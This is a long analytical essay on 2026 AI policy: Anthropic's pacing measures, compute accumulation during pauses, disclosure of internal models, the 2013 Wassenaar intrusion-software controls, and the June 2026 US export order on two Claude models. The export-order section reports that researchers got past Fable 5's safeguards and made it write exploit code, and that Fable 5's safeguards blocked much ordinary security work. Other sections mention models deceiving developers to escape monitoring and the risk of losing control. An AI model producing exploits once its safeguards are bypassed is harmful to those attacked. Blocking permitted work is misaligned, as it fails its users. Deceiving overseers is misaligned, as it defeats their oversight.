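In September, Amodei called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). By that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed (Parekh, *'All Together Now' in AI*, 2026), though Nvidia's Jensen Huang had spoken against the idea two days earlier. The companies wanted the government to make a slowdown binding on everyone. Amodei's plan had three steps: companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, democratic governments would work with industry to set the pace, and the United States would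 seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step, the only one a company could take alone.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, set out more concrete measures. In the table below, pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. Misuse classifiers are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

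| Measure | What it limits | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to pretraining | The start of pretraining for the next frontier model, for at least six weeks (November to January) | Smaller-scale research and development |
| Pause in general release | The public launch of new frontier models until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers | Sales of existing models, and use of new ones by staff or selected customers |
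| Waiting period | Research with a new frontier model to improve later models, for 14 days after its training | Other uses of the new model, and the same research with older models |

Anthropic may extend the pretraining delay if its safety and security work has not gone well enough by January. The pause in release has no fixed end. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model and strengthened its monitoring. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to safety and security.

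### Research that makes up the lost time

A company that postpones pretraining still has its researchers and chips. The researchers can test new methods in small experiments, train existing models further, and use those models to write code. The postponed run then benefits from what they learned.

Suppose better algorithms cut the computing a model needs by two-thirds each year, an estimate Scher and colleagues cite, and the company's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. Over six weeks, algorithms would make the run about 13% more efficient, and the company would have about 11% more computing power. A run that would have taken 90 days would then take about 71, so the company would recover about 19 of the 42 days it gave up. This is consistent with Amodei's claim, in an essay footnote that Rojas quotes, that continued research will make up "some (but far from all) of the delay".

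The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities in the long run by a median of only two to three days, about 5% to 7% of its length, because research and development continue (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The two statements can both be right, because Amodei was writing about the delay to one model, while the AI Futures Project was estimating when AI would reach dangerous capabilities. That date depends on all the research done before then. For about six weeks, Anthropic's researchers would have the help of a somewhat weaker model than they otherwise would, but the rest of their work would go on. The reasoning behind the estimate is sound, but the exact number of days deserves little weight because it comes from a simulation of how AI speeds up AI research,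 which nobody can yet check against events.

The 14-day wait could have a larger effect because it would apply to every new frontier model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept up the wait while AI took over more and more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. Lifland expects this to delay the automation of research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

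*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. These results do not independently confirm Lifland's, but they help explain them. The delays are longer than a single wait because each late model also slows work on the next. They are modest because researchers keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The 126-day delay is about a third of a year, whereas Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

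Some critics want development to stop altogether. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, uses MIRI's image of driving through fog towards a cliff, and compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. If six more generations of Claude separated the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability, as he imagines, six 14-day waits would add only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each wait.

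A rule could regulate research computing instead of training runs. The AI Futures Project favours a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research and development. This would cover small experiments as well as large runs, so a company could not avoid the limit by moving its chips from one to the other. Amodei is open to such a cap but prefers to block the training or deployment of models that lack adequate safeguards, because that would give companies a reason to develop safeguards. A cap would not give them this incentive, since it would apply to all companies whether or not they are careful.

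A research cap would also be harder to verify, because the same chips can serve customers in the morning and run experiments in the afternoon. An inspector would have to know what each group of chips was doing. No practical cap would affect the algorithmic improvements that, as Scher noted, take only a few chips. A research cap would close the largest gap in the November measures, but only for companies that let inspectors examine their work closely.

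### Chips that accumulate during a pause

Davidson's "dry tinder" objection to Plan A also applies to a long pause, because factories keep making chips while developers hold their training runs at a fixed size. Suppose a company's usable computing power grows g-fold each year, and its largest run always uses the same share of that power for the same number of days. After a pause of T years, the company can do a run g^T times as large as its last one before the pause. If g is 2.5, roughly Epoch AI's estimate of annual growth in sales of AI computing power, the first run after a two-year pause could be about six times as large (2.5^2).

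Better algorithms would make the jump larger. If they cut the computing needed by two-thirds each year, chips and algorithms together would give the first run after a two-year pause about 56 times the effective computing power of the last run before it. Over a six-week delay, the gain would be only about a quarter. Accumulation is therefore negligible for Anthropic's delay, but could be serious for the multi-year pauses some safety advocates want.

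Without a pause, developers would probably reach the larger size in several steps. They and outside researchers could study each model, and an alarming result might persuade the developers to stop before building the next. After a pause, developers could skip the intermediate sizes. Several companies might also be ready to start at the same time, because those behind would have had time to catch up. Each would then fear that another month of testing would give the others the lead, so a pause meant to reduce the risk of losing control could intensify the race.

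One objection is that the pause makes the step between models bigger but leaves the later run no larger than it would have been without a pause, and possibly smaller. If computing power grows sixfold in two years, companies that never paused could also do a run six times as large by then, and they would have had dangerous models for longer. The pause also gives safety researchers two more years, although they would have no newer models to study during that time.

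Growth in computing power may also slow. Companies buy many chips because they expect to train and sell better models, so a long pause could weaken demand. If g fell to 1.5, the jump after two years would be a little over twofold. This objection applies more to a broad halt than to pauses like those of 2026. Anthropic still sells its existing models and needs chips to run them. A company could later use those chips for training.

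The jump also may not happen. A run six times as large needs more data and a larger group of well-connected chips, and developers usually test their methods on smaller runs first. Governments could also lift the pause gradually. If they let the maximum size double every six months, a sixfold increase would take about 16 months, and inspectors could examine models along the way. An authority would have to keep to that schedule while every company had the hardware to go faster. A voluntary pause has no such authority, so the first company to abandon it would put pressure on the rest.

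Accumulation is therefore a strong reason to plan how a long pause will end, but a weak reason not to start one. Governments could also slow chip production, but they would need control over factories, which is much of what would let MIRI's draft entrench its founders.

### What companies have and what outsiders see

Holding back a model from general release reduces the risk that criminals will misuse it, but it also prevents independent researchers, journalists and most governments from trying it. If the company keeps improving its internal models, their lead over the public versions grows. The same lag in time also represents a larger gap when progress speeds up. If development is twice as fast as before, a six-month lead equals what used to be a year of progress.

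METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. It reviewed performance data on released and unreleased models, along with computing and staffing records, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. Its estimate of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how it analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when it included models from other companies.

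The public cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions and say which relied on redacted material. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, so even METR saw less than employees could.

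Anthropic had published its own risk report in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was close to Anthropic's central estimate but left out how near the figure was to two and how uncertain the company was. These omissions matter because the speed-up was relevant to a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

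METR's work shows how much outsiders depend on what a company agrees to disclose. It cannot show that a pause in release made Anthropic more secretive, because METR finished it before Anthropic announced the November measures. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate reason, since publishing the evidence might intensify racing or help less careful companies, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. Better disclosure rules could reduce this conflict, though not remove it, because a company could disclose how capable its internal models are, or how much they speed up research, without revealing the methods behind them.

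Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, described a more extreme version in his 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical*. He expects a company that has automated its research to be tempted to tell only a small group. Only a few safety researchers could then examine the system, and they would work for the company that wanted to use it. He thinks this would make losing control more likely than if the wider scientific community could criticise the company's safety arguments. The same small group would also decide what the AI was for, which could give the group great power before anyone else knew there was a decision to make. He recommends that companies disclose what their systems can do and why they believe the systems are safe.

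Anthropic's slowdown is far from that scenario. It announced the measures publicly and has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture employee-like access to its models. But Anthropic chose to admit these evaluators, and another company could adopt the same pause on release without admitting any. Companies are also easier to watch in some respects than secret government projects, since their employees are less likely to break secrecy laws by raising a concern.

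### Whether the law covers models used only inside a company

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly covers internal use. Its strictest rules apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10^26 FLOP. These companies must publish a general safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. Companies must report serious incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, whether or not they have released the model. The law protects employees who report certain dangers.

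The public learns less about a particular internal model. SB 53 requires a public report on a new frontier model only when the developer makes it available to others, so pausing release also postpones the report. The quarterly summaries go to state officials and are confidential. The law does not let officials stop a company from training a model or using it internally.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's SB 53, so it covers internal use in broadly the same way and has the same gap. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53.

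The European Union's AI Act mainly covers models that companies place on the EU market. Its preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company might argue that this exclusion covers a model it uses only for research. A regulator might reply that the research is essential to the company's commercial models.

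The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, goes somewhat further. Companies that sign it agree to assess the most serious risks throughout a model's development, including before release. But they have to give the EU's AI Office a full report on a model only when they place it on the market. The code therefore covers a model well if the company is preparing to sell it in Europe, but its coverage is doubtful if the company never intends to sell the model.

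A different trigger for risk assessments would close most of this gap. In his November essay, Amodei proposes that companies complete a risk assessment whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government could block either step if the risk to the public was unacceptable, and every frontier company would have to admit evaluators. Delaying release would then not delay the assessment. Lifland supports these ideas but warns that decisions to block a model would be contentious because the science of risk assessment is still poor. Officials would also need enough expertise to question a company that knew far more about the model than they did.

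### The case for pausing anyway

The estimate of two to three days measures only how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. Anthropic said the delay was meant to improve the alignment of its next model and the security of its weights. If a thief could steal the weights today but not in January, waiting makes sense even if dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time. Waiting also makes sense if it lets better monitoring be ready before a new model is. The employees who moved to safety and security may matter more than the delay itself, particularly if they stay there when pretraining resumes.

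The delay also gives rivals time to catch up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival were three months behind, losing six weeks would cut the lead almost in half. If continued research recovered 19 of the 42 days, as in the example above, the loss would be closer to a quarter. The displacement that weakens a pause therefore also reduces how much of its lead a company loses, which makes it easier to pause without waiting for rivals.

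Anthropic itself argued against unilateral pauses earlier in 2026. In its policy, which Zvi quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it warned about one developer pausing to put safety measures in place while others kept training and deploying. Amodei still considers a general halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because of his fears about authoritarian states. He hopes instead that a visible example will pressure other companies to follow. The heads of several rivals supported slowing down in September, which is encouraging, but agreeing required far less of them than postponing a training run would.

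The pause could also help governments reach an agreement. Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research and development soon, to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. He expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so slowing down at home cannot be enough. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind. He sees some value even in Anthropic's short wait, as practice.

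A six-week delay at one company is weak evidence of what the United States would do, and China has no way to confirm the delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false announcement. Evaluators inside the company could settle the question for Americans, but China would need its own inspectors or another check it trusted before it could rely on a pause. A pause on large training runs would be the easiest part of the slowdown to put in a treaty, because training runs are easier to check than the research that continues around them. The AI Futures Project estimates that this part also delays dangerous AI the least.

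## The 2013 export controls on intrusion software and their effect on security research

Most conflicts between AI risk aims are still predictions or have only a few months of evidence behind them, but export controls on hacking tools have a much longer record. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 states that coordinate their export controls, agreed to restrict products connected with "intrusion software". Its members wanted to keep surveillance tools from governments that would use them against their critics. But the wording also covered tools and information that security researchers send across borders to get flaws fixed. A rule meant to limit abusive surveillance could therefore have made it harder to prevent attacks that exploit those flaws.

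### The case for controlling surveillance exports

*Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) traces the controls to the Arab Spring, which revealed that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. Campaigners pressed the British government to restrict exports of programs that could intercept a person's email, messages and webcam. Britain and France then negotiated two additions to Wassenaar's list of goods with both civilian and military uses, one on intrusion software and one on equipment for monitoring internet traffic. According to *International agreement reached controlling export of mass and intrusive surveillance technology* (Omanovic, 2013), the British proposal targeted "offensive cyber tools", meaning the malicious software that governments use to take control of a device.

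Human rights groups supported the additions. Privacy International, a British campaign group, welcomed them cautiously in an article carried by IFEX, but said they could have covered more. In May 2014, *Recommendations for the Implementation of the 2013 Wassenaar Arrangement Changes* (Anderson, 2014), a joint submission with Access Now, Reporters Without Borders and two other organisations, praised the US government for acting. It called uncontrolled exports to countries with dubious human rights records a growing threat. A licence requirement lets officials stop a sale before the buyer uses the product on anyone, which a later lawsuit cannot do.

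The agreement had no legal force of its own. Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2013) explains that each state writes the controls into its own law and decides alone whether to grant a licence. Privacy International hoped officials would give enough weight to human rights in these decisions.

### A definition based on what software does

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2013) lists three new entries for intrusion software and a new definition. To meet the definition, software must be designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. It must also either extract or change data, or alter a program's normal execution path so that the program runs instructions from outside.

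Two of the three entries covered equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but no entry covered intrusion software itself. These two were meant for products like the one that Hacking Team, an Italian company, sold to police forces and intelligence agencies to spy on people by breaking into their devices. The third entry covered technology for developing intrusion software, including both technical information and programs.

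The definition applies whatever the user's purpose and whether or not the device's owner has agreed. Suppose a researcher in Berlin finds a flaw in a phone made in California. To show that the flaw is serious, she writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to get past the phone's protections and run her own instructions. Her code fits the definition. The manufacturer needs her notes on how to build the exploit in order to fix the phone, though a criminal could use them to break into it. Because the notes are technology for developing intrusion software, she might need a licence to send them to the manufacturer.

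Other defensive work had the same problem. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their networks and report the weak points, use software that delivers exploits. Security products also modify the code of the systems they protect, and Hinck reports that Symantec, FireEye and other vendors thought the definition covered some of their products. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) expresses more concern about researchers who share the software that criminals use to control botnets (networks of hijacked computers).

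An article in Just Security warned that governments would struggle to write rules that covered FinFisher, a commercial spyware product, without also covering information about vulnerabilities or programs that install updates automatically. The drafters had tried to describe the spyware trade by its technical features, which much of the security industry shared.

### The American proposal of May 2015

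BIS, the agency behind the American chip controls, proposed its version of the controls on 20 May 2015. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), the notice in the Federal Register, said the controls would cover penetration-testing products that use intrusion software, and unpublished research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Exporters would need a licence for every country except Canada. BIS would normally refuse one for any product that supported zero-day exploits, which use flaws the manufacturer has not yet fixed, and it could ask applicants for source code. It would look favourably on exports to American subsidiaries and close business partners in friendly countries, and would consider human rights in other cases. BIS said it did not know what the effects would be and asked companies whether the rule would harm legitimate research.

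The American proposal went further than Wassenaar required, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. EFF (2015) pointed out that Britain's rules did not try to control exploits themselves or interfere with vulnerability reporting. Hinck says that human rights and internet freedom groups joined the industry in opposing the American rule. They could, without contradiction, want governments to license sales of spying products and object to a rule that covered a researcher's bug report.

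The online docket shows 264 comments, but the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also accepted comments by email, later put the total at almost 300. Its *Information Security Controls* (2021) summarised three main complaints: the entries covered more than their drafters intended, they would burden legitimate business with unnecessary licences, and the control on technology could cripple research.

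Google (2015) said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because the proposed rule could cover emails, bug-tracking systems and in-person conversations. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, wrote that the proposal would directly affect his work and remained vague despite the explanations BIS had published.

These were predictions about a rule that never took effect. Google's figure depended on reading the rule broadly, and BIS had said that information about a vulnerability and its causes would not need a licence. BIS also expected to issue broad licences, which might have reduced the number of applications. But a company that read a vague export rule too narrowly could break the law, so its lawyers had good reason to read it broadly.

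### HP's withdrawal from a contest in Japan

The best-documented harm occurred in Japan, where the controls were already in force. The computer company HP ran the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that bought details of software flaws and passed them to the manufacturers. HP had been due to take part in Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest in Tokyo in November 2015 in which researchers broke into phones. On 2 September, the contest's organiser, Ruiu (2015), announced in *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)* that HP had withdrawn over Japan's version of the controls. Ruiu, who was looking for other sponsors, called this the first real research casualty of the new wording.

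HP gave the same reason in a statement quoted in SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*, citing the difficulty of getting import and export licences in real time. At the contest, HP would buy each exploit as soon as a researcher demonstrated it and immediately send the details to the phone's maker. Jewel Timpe, a research manager at HP, told Threatpost there was no clear way to make those transfers quickly without breaking the rules. HP reportedly spent about $1 million on legal advice. Timpe would not confirm the figure, but Ruiu insisted it was accurate.

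HP's withdrawal is good evidence that the controls disrupted defensive work, but weak evidence that they made anyone's phone less secure. The contest was to go ahead without HP, and nobody has shown that a particular flaw went unfixed because of the withdrawal. HP still planned to attend the sister contest in Vancouver the following spring. Both Timpe and Ruiu found Canada's rules much clearer than Japan's, although both countries were implementing the same agreement. Some of the harm therefore came from how Japan had implemented it.

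The disruption was also temporary. Gorenc (2017) announced in *Mobile Pwn2Own 2017 Returns to Tokyo* that the Zero Day Initiative would hold the contest in Tokyo on 1 and 2 November 2017, with more than $500,000 in prizes. Wassenaar members agreed the exemptions for security research only in December, so the exemptions cannot explain the contest's return. Organisers may have found a way to work within the existing rules, which suggests that the burden was heavy at first but not prohibitive.

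### Renegotiating the text

At a congressional hearing on 12 January 2016, Ann Ganzer of the State Department said that with the information she had by then, "clearly we would have negotiated differently", according to Nextgov's *Wassenaar Arrangement could get a redo over cyber* (2016). On 29 February, Langevin (2016), in *Renegotiation of Wassenaar Arrangement Intrusion Software Controls*, told the House of Representatives that the Obama administration had decided to renegotiate the text. The Export Compliance Training Institute reports that the administration promised not to implement the 2013 controls and to seek their complete removal. It did not secure their removal, because Wassenaar decides by consensus and other members wanted to keep the controls.

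The sources differ slightly on the dates of the changes. Hinck says that the American negotiators failed to obtain narrower language in December 2016, and both he and BIS date all the main changes to December 2017. But the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017), issued that February, shows that the 2016 meeting had already amended the opening words of the equipment and software entries. Members therefore probably adopted the phrase "command and control" at that meeting, in place of the broad phrase about operating or communicating with intrusion software. The new phrase better describes the products that surveillance companies sell.

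The exemptions came in December 2017. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) for 7 December lists new notes on "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response". The controls on technology no longer apply when people share information to get a vulnerability fixed or to deal with an attack, provided the information goes to those responsible for the repair or for coordinating it. Another note exempted software that only provides basic updates. Governments kept the right to check whether exporters were using the exemptions honestly.

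### The American rule of 2021

BIS published a new rule on 21 October 2021. It took effect on 7 March 2022, after a delay of about six weeks, and BIS issued a final version on 26 May. The rule includes the Wassenaar exemptions and adds a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets exporters proceed without applying for permission if the destination, recipient and intended use all qualify.

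Most destinations qualify for the exception, apart from countries under American embargo. Government buyers in countries that raise security or weapons concerns generally do not, and private buyers in some of those countries also face restrictions. Exporters lose the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the product on a computer system without its owner's permission. This condition separates authorized penetration testing from unauthorized intrusion, a distinction the 2013 definition did not make.

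| Export from the United States | 2015 proposal | Rule in force since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining an exploit to a manufacturer in Germany so that it can fix the flaw | Licence needed | No licence |
| Selling a controlled penetration-testing tool to a private company in France for use on its own network | Licence needed | No licence |
| Selling the same tool to a government agency in China | Licence needed | Licence needed |

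The new rule drew 12 comments, compared with almost 300 in 2015. The drop suggests that the exemptions had met the main objections, although some critics may have lost interest after six years.

### What purpose and recipient tests can do

The drafters had defined the restricted items by technical function, but attackers and defenders use the same functions. Narrower technical wording helped exclude some ordinary products, but it could not distinguish a researcher's exploit from a spy's, because the code may be identical. Tests of purpose and recipient could make that distinction, and they preserved the original aim, since a company selling a surveillance system to an abusive government still needs a licence. Most of the conflict therefore came from the rule's design, and better drafting reduced it. Drafters face a similar problem with AI models that can find software flaws, and security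 researchers opposed the June 2026 export order on two Claude models.

However, purpose is harder to check than function. An official can examine a program and see that it defeats a phone's protections, but needs other evidence to learn what the buyer will do with it. The exception leaves the exporter to make the first judgement about the buyer's purpose, and a dishonest buyer can claim to be a tester. Regulators have to look for such lies afterwards, when the buyer may already have copied the software.

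The tests also gave honest exporters new work. One company told BIS that researchers would have to check whether foreign colleagues worked for a government before talking to them, which would discourage collaboration. BIS accepted in the Federal Register that exporters would sometimes have to check, but kept the requirement because governments could otherwise obtain tools through people acting for them. The aims themselves conflict here, because any exemption wide enough to make these checks unnecessary would also give an intelligence service an easy way to get the tools.

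Other commenters thought the exemptions were too narrow because researchers often share techniques to prevent future attacks, when there is no particular flaw to repair or incident to investigate. BIS replied that much of this information fell outside the rule, and promised further guidance instead of changing the text. Several commenters also found the rule too complicated. BIS simplified the rule's structure in 2022, but also had to close a loophole that let an exporter add encryption to an intrusion tool and ship it under the more lenient rules for encryption products.

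Four years passed between the original controls and the exemptions, and more than eight before the American controls took effect. Until then, the United States had no specific control on intrusion software, although its encryption rules already covered many of the products. The delay hurt the human rights aim as well as the researchers, who spent years uncertain about what they could share. The drafters could have avoided much of this by including the exemptions in 2013.

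It is less clear how much surveillance the controls prevented. The European Union has had intrusion software on its control list since 2015, but Hinck reports continuing revelations that European companies had sold surveillance products to Middle Eastern dictators. Some of those sales may have predated the controls, and others may have been licensed. The exemptions let researchers work more freely, but governments could still choose to license surveillance sales.

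## The June 2026 US export order on two Claude models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two AI models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Officials feared that hostile states would use the models to find and exploit software flaws. Defenders need the same abilities to find and repair flaws, a problem that Wassenaar's 2013 controls also had. Because of the order, American as well as foreign defenders lost access to the models, most of them for at least two weeks. The order also cut off America's allies, which gave them a reason to get their AI elsewhere.

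### From release to withdrawal

The two products share one underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to a small number of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for cybersecurity defenders. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

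On 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a company source as saying that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for every customer that evening.

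| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public, worldwide | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide, with stricter safeguards | Approved US organisations, with other partners still waiting |

### A private letter as a licensing rule

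Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the order through an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public comment period that BIS held for its intrusion software rule. The department has used these letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. It had never before used one to keep a product from all foreigners.

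Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a rule against exports that might end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. That rule covers only a few countries, so it hardly explains the order's ban on Canadians.

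It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Giving someone a model's weights would probably be a release, but Fable users receive only answers to prompts. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that members thought it had none.

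The department's best reply is probably that foreign laboratories could use a model's answers for distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the rules do not treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the legal framework plausible on its face, particularly for answers that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, but is less sure that it could support a ban on all foreign use. An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the department withdrew the order.

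The order was the first known American export control on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Earlier controls on AI dealt mainly with chips, which a buyer keeps after the rules change. A developer can cut off or restore access to a closed model within hours, which makes access attractive for a government to control in an emergency. That speed also leaves customers with little protection against a mistake. If the department's reading of the law is right, it can stop any American developer from serving foreigners, and it doesn't have to publish a standard first. A developer that cannot identify its foreign users would then have to stop serving everyone.

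### The government's reason

Anthropic had called an earlier Mythos model too dangerous to release broadly. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher who thought the government had simply taken the company at its word.

The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. They had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the finding with the White House, Kahn reports. Tom's Hardware reports that David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, said officials asked Anthropic to fix the safeguard or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" when Amodei refused.

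The fear behind the order was reasonable. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Since Fable 5 is the same model, only its safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. On 9 June, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, announced "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak" of Fable 5, meaning a way to unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. The Stack, which reported this, could not establish whether the announcement influenced the order. But if officials had waited for a finished jailbreak, attackers might have had it before the officials acted.

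Anthropic disputed how serious Amazon's finding was. It later tested eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had a large financial stake in the outcome, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the tests, since most of these models are on public sale. The results are good evidence that this particular bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have, but they provide less evidence about what the next bypass might allow.

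Some critics suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of its models, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. But two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. That suggests officials were worried about the technology as well as Anthropic, though OpenAI negotiated a launch rather than facing a shutdown as Anthropic did.

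### Who lost more, defenders or attackers

On 14 June, Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, sent Lutnick an open letter asking him to withdraw the order. More than 80 security executives and experts had signed it by the time Reuters reported it. Two days later, more than 100 had signed, including people from Google, Adobe and Zoom, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The signers wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it.

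The signers also wrote that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks. This weakens their complaint, because if other models were about as good, attackers and defenders alike could switch to them and lose little. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* points out that the order did not cover OpenAI's Daybreak, which also finds and repairs vulnerabilities. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7 also remained available.

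The claim holds up better for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, too short for many security teams to depend on it, and its safeguards blocked so much ordinary security work that professionals joked about them on launch day. Mythos 5's authorised users were all defenders, so shutting it down took away a tool that attackers were not supposed to have. If Glasswing partners could still use Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that the order did not name, their loss was smaller.

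Attackers probably had nothing equal to Mythos 5. The Wall Street Journal reported that China had matched Anthropic in cybersecurity, but mtslive objects in *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* that this rested on one narrow test and a Chinese security company's claims. A large lead over other models makes Mythos 5 more valuable to defenders but also more damaging if attackers obtain it. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says officials also thought some of Anthropic's partners were too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern would be a better reason to remove one partner than to remove all of them.

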